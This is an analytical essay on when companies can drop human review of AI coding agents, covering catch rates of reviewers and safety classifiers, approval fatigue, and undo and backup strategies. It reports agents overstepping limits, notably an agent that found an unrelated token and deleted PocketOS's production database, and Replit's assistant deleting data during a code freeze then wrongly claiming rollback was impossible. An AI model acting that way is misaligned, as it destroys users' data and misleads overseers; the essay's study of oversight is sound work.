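These methods are a real advance for measuring single answers, but they help much less with estimating *q*. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for one given input, and *Iterative Unalignment* also fixes the prompt. A company needs the average over all its tasks, including the ones nobody has thought of. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses part of this problem, which is choosing which prompts to sample more when the budget is fixed. Long runs are also difficult because an agent can take hundreds of steps, and the weights multiply across them. If the unsafe version is 5% more likely than the original to take each step, the weight changes by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps.

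Finally, a company can remove review from a few tasks first and stop if anything goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock likewise suggest pilot studies, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. If the true *q* is 1 in 5,000, ten times the limit, a trial of 1,000 tasks without review has an 18% chance of at least one catastrophic action and an expected loss of $100,000. The company can limit any loss by keeping the agent away from its most valuable data, but it then learns little about how the agent behaves with that data.

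### Using what the company already believes

Few companies start from complete ignorance, because they have usually used an earlier model. Littlewood and Strigini describe a prior belief with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Applied to agents, the company reasons roughly as if it had already seen *a* catastrophic actions in *b* tasks. After *n* more tasks with *x* catastrophic actions, its average estimate is:

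average *q* = (*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *n*)

Suppose the company's experience suggests a rate of about 1 in 50,000, which it represents as *a* = 1 and *b* = 50,000. Its agent has *p* = 5%, so the average *q* has to fall below 1 in 83,000. After about 33,000 clean tasks, or eight months, the average reaches 1/(50,000 + 33,000), and the company can remove review. If one catastrophic action occurs in that time, the average rises to about 1 in 42,000, and the company needs about 117,000 tasks in total, with no further catastrophic actions.

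The result depends heavily on the starting point. With *b* = 200,000, the company could remove review on the first day without a test, but with *b* = 1,000 it would need about 82,000 clean tasks. A developer's good record doesn't justify much optimism. Starting from no opinion about a method that has then succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last ten models all met the limit, there is still an 8% chance that the next one won't.

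### Deciding while *q* is uncertain

A risk-neutral company, one that cares only about its average loss, can use the average *q* in the break-even equation, because expected loss is proportional to *q*. It should not use the most likely value. Suppose the company is 90% sure that *q* is 1 in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 5,000. The average is about 1 in 48,000, just over the limit, even though the most likely value is one-twentieth of the limit. If agents with a higher *q* also tend to cause larger losses, the company has to average the product *q*·*L* instead.

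This company should probably keep review a little longer, because it can learn a lot by reviewing another 5,000 tasks, which costs only $25,000. If those tasks include no catastrophic action, caught or uncaught, the chance that *q* is 1 in 5,000 falls from 10% to about 4%, and the average value of *q* falls to around 1 in 113,000. The company can then remove review if *p* is low enough.

To meet a fixed maximum rate, the company has to show that *q* is very unlikely to exceed it, so it needs an upper bound on *q*. For someone with no prior opinion, *n* clean tasks give an average of 1/*n* for *q* and a 95% upper bound of 3/*n*. Meeting a limit of 1 in 50,000 therefore takes 50,000 clean tasks if the company goes by average loss and 150,000 if it has to meet a fixed maximum. Whoever sets the maximum also has to choose the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes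 uses 50% for vehicle components, which would lower the requirement to about 35,000 clean tasks.

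## What human review catches, and which actions to review

A company that keeps its reviewers while it gathers evidence about *q* is relying on them to stop a catastrophic action if the agent attempts one. The running example assumes that they stop half of such actions. If they stop none, the company is paying them only to find ordinary failures.

Reviewers catch different problems depending on whether they check the code an agent produces or the actions it takes along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the two because an action's effects may never appear in the code. A team that reviews both probably gets most of its *d_f* from reading the code and most of its *d_c* from approving the actions, so it should decide separately whether each kind of review is worth the cost.

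### How many dangerous actions people stop

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts before it made its classifier the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It sells Claude Code and ran the study itself. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. The testers answered the agent's permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

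The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier did equally well in long and short sessions.

Developers may do better in their own work, where they could lose their own files. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people presumably miss more of the subtle ones. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people don't look closely. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because most commands are safe. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans give people more to disagree with, but people may also read them more carefully, because a plan appears only once and describes the work in words.

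Many commands run without a permission prompt, so *d_c* is zero for them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or set Claude Code to stop prompting for shell commands.

A separate experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of these, and an automated model reviewer stopped about 54%.

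The two experiments differ in how common bad actions were. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were bad, and the whole day had only 18 actions, so participants had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many safe ones, which is closer to real work but still far from it. If a task in the running example takes 100 actions and *q* is 1 in 50,000, only one action in five million is catastrophic, so someone who approved everything without reading it would almost always be right.

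### Why people stop looking

Human review has other problems besides *approval fatigue*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which reviews decades of research on automation, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose track of the state of the system. For example, an engineer who hasn't touched the backup scripts for months may not know that a folder the agent is about to delete is still in use. Over time, people also lose the skills needed to judge the work.

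The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In the break-even equation, *d_c* may therefore fall as the agent improves. If a better model cuts *q* to a tenth and its reviewers, trusting its good record, catch half as much as before, the catastrophic loss that review prevents falls to a twentieth. The company then reaches its break-even point sooner, partly because its reviewers catch less.

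This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbots. Still, its account fits both the decline that Anthropic measured over long sessions and what users report. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its agent is safe.

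People can also read a prompt carefully and still not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, more attention would not have helped much because the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

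### What an automatic check catches

A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. The one in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and allows or blocks each action it checks. It ignores the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass checks those again.

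Anthropic launched this mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, so the second pass trades some safety for far fewer interruptions.

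With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this question of consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that left it unclear how much the agent was allowed to touch. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel their old computing jobs, but other people's jobs have similar names. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier stopped 27 of those 142 and missed the other 115 (81%).

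Part of the gap comes from the system's design. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without running the classifier, and 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions were of those kinds. The classifier missed 70% of the 91 it checked and blocked 32% of the authorised actions it checked. A language model labelled the actions as authorised or unauthorised, though a person who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with it on 44.

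| Test | Dangerous actions | Who checked them | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | Paid testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The same commands | Classifier | 89% |
| Anthropic, earlier test | 52 real cases | Classifier | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | Classifier | 19% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the request | Users without software backgrounds | 60% |
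| Yan | The same actions | Model reviewer | 54% |

The classifier's results range from 19% to 89% mainly because the tests covered different dangers. A reviewer can recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing exactly what the user meant. In the ambiguous requests, an authorised and an unauthorised action could look almost the same, and only the user's intention separated them. Ji and colleagues say their figure is not comparable with the 17% miss rate because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents from ordinary work. The classifier also changed between the tests. Before August, Anthropic strengthened it with help from the safety firm Apollo Research, and its miss rate on Apollo's simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

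None of these figures is the catch rate for agents in general. The 89% is somewhat reassuring for a company mainly worried about an agent wiping the wrong server, but the 19% is more relevant if its staff give vague instructions on systems that several teams share.

Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

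### When review is too weak to be worth its price

With the testers' catch rate in place of the assumed 50%, the running example's limit for catastrophic actions becomes:

*q*\* = $5 / (0.136 × $500,000) = about 1 in 13,600

The limit was 1 in 50,000, so the company can now drop review for an agent nearly four times as likely to take a catastrophic action. This can reverse the decision to keep review. For the agent with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000, review was worth $6.50 per task. If reviewers still stop 80% of ordinary failures but only 13.6% of catastrophic actions, review is worth $4.68, less than its $5 cost. The company would then remove review, even though the agent is as likely as before to destroy the database.

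With a more dangerous agent, the company also has to decide separately whether to run it at all. Suppose an agent makes no ordinary mistakes, takes a catastrophic action in 7 of 100,000 tasks, and does work worth $30 per task. At the 13.6% catch rate, review prevents $4.76 of losses per task and costs $5, so it isn't worthwhile. But the agent isn't worth running either way, because the expected loss is $35 per task without review, and the remaining losses plus the cost of review total $35.24 with it.

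The same agent would be worth running with better reviewers. If they stopped half of the catastrophic actions, the remaining losses and the cost of review would come to $22.50, leaving $7.50 of the $30. They would have to stop at least 29% for the company to break even. A company that finds its review isn't worth the price should therefore ask whether the agent is safe enough to run without review or the reviewers are missing too many catastrophic actions. If the reviewers are the problem, it should improve the review or switch the agent off.

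An automatic check could also make this agent worth running. If the classifier stops 89% of catastrophic actions, the expected loss falls from $35 to about $3.90 per task, and *q* falls to about 1 in 130,000. A human reviewer who stops half of the remaining catastrophic actions isn't worth the cost when *q* is below 1 in 50,000, so the company can remove human approval. If the classifier stops only the 19% that Ji and colleagues measured, the expected loss is still $28.35, and *q* is about 1 in 18,000. The agent would then barely be worth running without human review, and a careful reviewer would still save more than the review costs.

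Anthropic's experiment also shows that an inattentive person adds little to a good classifier. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. For the agent in this example, their review would cost $5 per task and prevent about 20 cents of further losses.

### Which actions to ask about

So far we have assumed that a person reviews either every action or none. Deming's all-or-nothing rule makes sense when every item carries about the same risk, but the risk of an agent's actions varies. An agent may read a file in one step and delete a database in the next step of the same task.

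For a single action, let *w* be the probability that it is wrong, *H* the loss if it goes ahead and is wrong, *d* the probability that a person would stop it in that case, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking prevents an expected loss of *w*·*d*·*H*, so it is worthwhile when:

*w*·*d*·*H* > *c*

This is the break-even equation for one action and one kind of harm. Suppose a careful two-minute review at $60 an hour costs $2 and catches half of the wrong actions. The losses in the table are also illustrative.

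| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a scratch file | $2 | Never worth asking |
| Send an email to a customer | $400 | 1% |
| Delete a table in the live database | $500,000 | 1 in 125,000 |

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a version of this rule for a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a doubtful one instead of classifying it. The machine should reject a pattern when the probability of error exceeds a threshold. If a correct answer carries no penalty, that threshold is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. Chow showed that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejections.

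With *d* set to 1, the rule for agents has the same threshold as Chow's, *c*/*H*. A weaker reviewer raises the threshold, and at the testers' 13.6% an action has to be about seven times as likely to be wrong before asking is worthwhile. Chow's basic rule also treats every error as equally harmful, so it needs only one threshold. An agent needs a different threshold for each action, because a wrong deletion can do a hundred thousand times as much harm as overwriting a scratch file.

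Estimating *w* is the difficult part. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a language model to score the risk of 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately ambiguous or difficult. The system could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to a person. The labels of safe and dangerous were uncertain too. Real colleagues disagree about risk, and so did three reviewers that a model simulated with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

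### Asking only about irreversible actions

A simpler approach is to ignore *w* and ask about every action that can't be undone, since those actions have a large *H*. This would be impractical if agents took such actions constantly. In the study behind the 0.8% figure, Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API. Claude found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% had some human involvement, and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

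The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, those marking no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some marked involvement where there was none. Even when a person took part in the conversation, they may not have looked at the action in question. However, the figure may miss people who check the work later for a customer, because Anthropic can't see those checks.

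The 0.8% figure also has weaknesses. Claude had to judge from the context whether an action was reversible, and it couldn't tell real work from tests. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that make hundreds of small edits count for more in the figure than agents that take a few consequential steps. An agent that handles refunds could have a far higher share of irreversible actions than one that writes code.

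Even so, the figure shows how much review a company might avoid. If a task takes 100 actions and 0.8% are irreversible, an agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would ask 0.8 times per task on average, instead of 100. The requests would bunch together, with several in some tasks and none in many others.

At $60 an hour, $5 pays for five minutes of review, or three seconds for each of 100 prompts. A person can't judge a command well in three seconds. If the agent asks only about irreversible actions, spending two minutes on each prompt costs only $1.60 per task. Suppose every catastrophic action reaches the reviewer, and the extra time lets them stop half of these actions. For the agent with *q* = 7 in 100,000, review and the remaining losses then cost $19.10 per task, so an agent that wasn't worth running is now worth $10.90 more per task than it costs.

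Most of that gain depends on the reviewer using the extra time well. If they still stop only 13.6%, the $1.60 is worth spending because it prevents $4.76 of losses, but the total is $31.84 and the agent still isn't worth running.

People may review prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the share fell to 42%, even though the system now let some dangerous actions through unreviewed. But this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data on people. Anthropic's testers also got worse as the prompts piled up, but even early on they stopped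 only about 17% of dangerous commands, whereas the simulated reviewer starts out catching all of them.

Yan's experiment is less encouraging. Some participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval.

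This shows that a shorter list of prompts won't automatically make people more careful. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to exhaust anyone, so long sessions may still wear people down.

A company can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers stop 50 of 100 planted actions, the company knows their catch rate to within about ten percentage points. This is far easier than measuring *q*, because the company doesn't have to wait for the agent to do something terrible. The paper suggests giving reviewers a break, other work or retraining when they miss planted errors. It also warns that planting errors is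 a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without getting better at the job.

Planted errors would also give reviewers something to find. Without them, reviewers would see about 40,000 prompts for each catastrophic action, assuming 0.8 prompts per task and one such action in 50,000 tasks. At 200 tasks per working day, that is 160 prompts a day for a year.

Some engineers already choose which actions to review by what they could lose. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves most actions to the classifier but checks each one by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. The vendor chose these examples, but both follow the logic of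 the rule for single actions. The scientists, companies and officials who agreed on AI safety priorities in Singapore in 2026 similarly advise matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

### Dangerous actions that look routine

Selective review works only if the system recognises which actions are dangerous. If it recognises a share *g* of catastrophic actions and the reviewer stops a share *d* of those, then:

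*d_c* = *g*·*d*

A reviewer can't stop an action that the system never shows them, so one who stops half of what they see has a *d_c* of 0.4 if *g* is 80%, but only 0.1 if *g* is 20%. With review at $1.60 per task, the $30 agent is worth running only if *g* is at least 38%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the standard command. In one project folder, the command deletes only files that the computer can recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's history, because a file in that folder defines the command's "clean" step differently. The command's text is the same in both folders, so a system that judges reversibility from the text would treat it as routine either way. A person who saw the prompt would probably approve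 it too.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that judges commands by their effects instead. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files changed and which outside connections the command attempted, and gives a short report to a language model. Caper keeps the result if the model approves it; otherwise, it restores the workspace and sends the agent the reason.

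One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked the necessary command in only 1% of the harmless tasks. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the rate of harm was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

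These are large differences, although the team built the first set of tasks itself and ran each system only once per task. Caper also used a model as the approver, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions with the same report. They probably would, at least when the alternative is an opaque command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help reviewers focus on the actions that matter most.

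Caper can preview a command's effects only when they stay inside the isolated copy. It blocks outside connections during the trial run because restoring the workspace would not undo a sent email or a payment.

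## How undo and backups change the break-even point

Review lowers *q*, the chance that a catastrophic action goes ahead. Undo reduces the loss from the action without changing *q*. If an agent deletes the customer database and an engineer restores it by lunchtime, the company loses a morning instead of $500,000.

### The effective loss

Let *u* be the probability that recovery works after a catastrophic action. Let *R* be the cost of a successful recovery, including staff time, lost business and any data that people have to enter again. If recovery fails, the company bears the full loss *L*. The average, which replaces *L* in the break-even equation, is:

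effective loss = *u*·*R* + (1 − *u*)·*L*

Suppose that in the running example recovery works 95% of the time and costs $5,000 (both figures are illustrative). Then:

0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $4,750 + $25,000 = $29,750

*q*\* = $5 / (0.5 × $29,750) = about 1 in 3,000

Without undo, the limit on *q* was 1 in 50,000. For the agent with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000, undo reduces the share of the break-even budget used by catastrophic actions from 50% to 3%. The agent's total use of the budget falls from 130% to 83%, so the company can remove review even though the agent has not improved. With undo, ordinary failures use more of the budget than catastrophic actions if the agent has more than about 370 ordinary failures for every catastrophic action, compared with 6,250 without undo.

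Undo cuts this agent's expected catastrophic losses by $4.70 per task. Without undo, reviewers who stop half of the actions that cause these losses cut them by $2.50 per task. With undo in place, the same reviewers cut them by only another 15 cents.

The 5% of recoveries that fail account for $25,000 of the $29,750, or 84%. Halving the failure rate would save $12,375 per catastrophic action, compared with $2,375 from halving the cost of a successful recovery. A company should therefore improve the reliability of recovery before its speed.

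| Chance that recovery works | Effective loss | Share from failed recoveries | Limit *q*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | 100% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | $252,500 | 99% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 90% | $54,500 | 92% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 95% | $29,750 | 84% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 99% | $9,950 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | $5,000 | 0% | 1 in 500 |

The table assumes that failed recoveries are no worse than average, which is probably optimistic. The mistakes that destroy the most data may also be the most likely to destroy the backups. If the 5% of cases where recovery fails cost $2 million each, the effective loss is $104,750 and the limit is 1 in 10,500.

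### Snapshots and version history

A snapshot is a copy of some files, or of a whole machine, at one moment. Version history, such as the Git system that programmers use, keeps a series of copies of the files it is told to track. Both work for as long as the company keeps the copies, often months, but neither can restore changes made after the last copy. A company that restores from nightly backups therefore loses half a day's changes on average. Point-in-time recovery can restore most of those changes. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* describes one version, in which the system starts a new database from a backup and then replays the log of later changes up to a moment the user chooses, such as one minute before the deletion.

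A copy may cover less than people expect. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five failures of the kind agents cause, ran recovery 15 times, and checked whether work could continue afterwards. Git's restore and reset commands failed every time and typically left 73 differences behind, partly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. With a clean-up command added, recovery succeeded 12 out of 15 times, but it still failed where the agent had changed file permissions, which Git did not restore. Their own system, Cordon, recovered all 15 times, with a median rollback time of 4 milliseconds.

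Measured recovery rates like these are rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that researchers often propose ways to roll an agent back but almost never measure how well those methods work. Even 15 successes in 15 runs support only the conclusion that *u* is above about 82%, and these runs covered just five situations.

Undo must also cover running programs, because restoring an agent's files without its programs, or the reverse, leaves the two out of step (*DeltaBox*, 2026). *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both together and records only what has changed since the previous snapshot. With a snapshot after every step, it added 1% to the time for system administration tasks and less than 3% for software configuration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59% respectively. An earlier system for coding agents, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing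 for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. If an attempt costs $1 and the cost rises in proportion to the time, the slowest of these methods adds 59 cents per task, far less than the $4.70 that undo saves in the running example.

Copies also need to be stored where the same mistake can't delete them. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), keeping copies in more than one region did not stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

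### Delayed deletion

A system can also hide deleted data at first and erase it later. Until the data is erased, the user can get everything back, including changes made minutes before the deletion. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on the company's behalf.

Here *u* is at most the share of deletions that someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a table at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. A longer window only requires more storage, so a company that closes at weekends should probably choose a week. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting, such as an agent setting every price in the catalogue to zero.

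### Staging changes before they take effect

With staging, an agent's actions take effect only after they are approved. In Cordon, the agent's file changes go into a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the changes and messages together, then either releases or discards them. Undo is possible until the release, and it is nearly perfect because nothing has taken effect yet.

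Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which a series of reasonable-looking steps led to a harmful result. In one type, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files. An ordinary agent caused the harm in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed these workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would stop other kinds of harm. When a reviewer approved every risky batch, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

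Staging an agent's actions for later release helps only if a person or program checks the batch properly first. Some actions also can't wait. For example, an agent that needs a hotel's confirmation number to complete a visa form has to book the hotel first.

### Compensating actions

Once an action has taken effect outside the company's systems, the company can only offset it with a second action, such as refunding a wrong charge. Database researchers have used this idea since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the "saga", a long job split into steps that each have their own reversing action. How long the company has to act depends on the other party, such as a hotel that sets a deadline for free cancellation. The second action rarely restores everything, because the hotel may keep a fee and the customer has still seen the wrong charge.

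*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and looks up its reverse, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". After an error, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backwards through the log, reversing each step. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the system had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did this in two of three runs, while an earlier saga-based system did it once and ordinary agents never did. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs, and the team suspects that the model made up facts.

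Three runs are far too few to estimate *u*. But if *u* were two in three, the effective loss in the running example would be $170,000 and *q*\* would be 1 in 17,000, much closer to the case with no undo than to the 95% case.

These systems also need a rule for actions with no known reverse. Perera and colleagues assume that such actions have no lasting effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This misclassifies catastrophic actions, since a bank transfer that nobody can recall would count as harmless. Planarian rejects any outside request that it can't reverse, which is safer but limits what the agent can do. Its prototype handles only database changes. For each change, it saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows are new, all in one transaction. To roll back, it restores the old rows and deletes the new ones, starting with the latest change. On 50 database tasks,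 this added 3% to the total time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a compensating action can fail. Rolling back can also do new damage. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, crashes, and restarts from a snapshot taken before the payment. It has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested for this with live models. In one system, an agent that had already made a charge did not repeat it after a restart. In another, a person approved an action, then resumed the same saved session with a changed decision, and the agent carried out the original action again. The usual remedy is to record everything that has left the system in a separate log that a rollback does not erase.

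### How far undo can reach

| Where the harm is | Example | What can reverse it | What often remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local files and programs | The agent deletes a source folder | Snapshot or version history | Work since the last copy |
| Shared systems | The agent changes prices in the live database | Backup, delayed deletion or compensating change | Orders placed at the wrong prices |
| People outside the company | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | At best, a compensating action | Whatever the stranger has read, copied or kept |

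Local files are the easiest to restore because only the agent and its user are likely to have changed them. In a shared system, other people keep working after the mistake. Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent rollback only if nobody else changes the data the agent works with. If someone has corrected a customer's address since the agent's mistake, restoring the customer's old record erases the correction.

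Restoring a snapshot can't reverse an action's effects on outsiders. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that an email can't be unread once the wrong person has read it. Money can sometimes be recovered if the recipient or the bank cooperates. A customer's leaked medical history can't be replaced, but a company can change a leaked password in minutes, which may be soon enough to prevent misuse.

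This caps *u*. Suppose one catastrophic action in ten discloses something to outsiders and recovery always works for the other nine. Then *u* is 90%, the effective loss is $54,500, and *q*\* can't be higher than 1 in 5,500, however good the backups are. Disclosures would account for 92% of the remaining loss, so a company with good backups should reserve human approval mainly for messages, payments and publication. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so the approver can see whether recovery is possible.

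### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published a long account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. Railway offered narrower tokens, according to Abdelwahab,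 but its set-up process didn't make the choice clear.

The agent then sent a single deletion request, and the whole process took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold live data, and Railway's programming interface erased it immediately, without requiring confirmation. The 48-hour delay applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard. Railway also stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the request erased them too.

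PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS almost certainly recovered all or nearly all of its data, though reports disagree. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover its data from recent months, which matches Crane's first post, written before the rescue. The best later source is Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), in which both Crane and Railway say the data was recovered. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within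 30 minutes of stepping in. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Nobody independent seems to have checked every record, but Crane had already attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate the recovery.

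Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion request had made the backups look unavailable, which may be why recovery took two days to arrange. Although the recovery succeeded, *R* was still considerable because PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend to emergency work.

PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether even a low-level backup existed, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After an outage in May, a customer in *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart* received a reply from Railway's support bot that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had switched backups on. Crane got his data back after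 a post that millions of people have now seen. A company can use the same *u* in its own calculation only if it expects the same attention.

The relevant value of *u* is the chance of recovery after the specific action. A backup on the same volume may work well after a bad software update, but it is useless if the volume is deleted. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests and now also delays the deletion of backups, so an agent making the same request today would probably cause only an inconvenience.

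### The Replit deletion and trial restores

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Vanlightly, the assistant told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. PocketOS, by contrast, believed it had backups, but they turned out to be gone.

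If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have borne the full loss even though he could have avoided it. So *u* also depends on whether anyone attempts the recovery, and the agent that caused the damage is an unreliable source of advice on whether to try.

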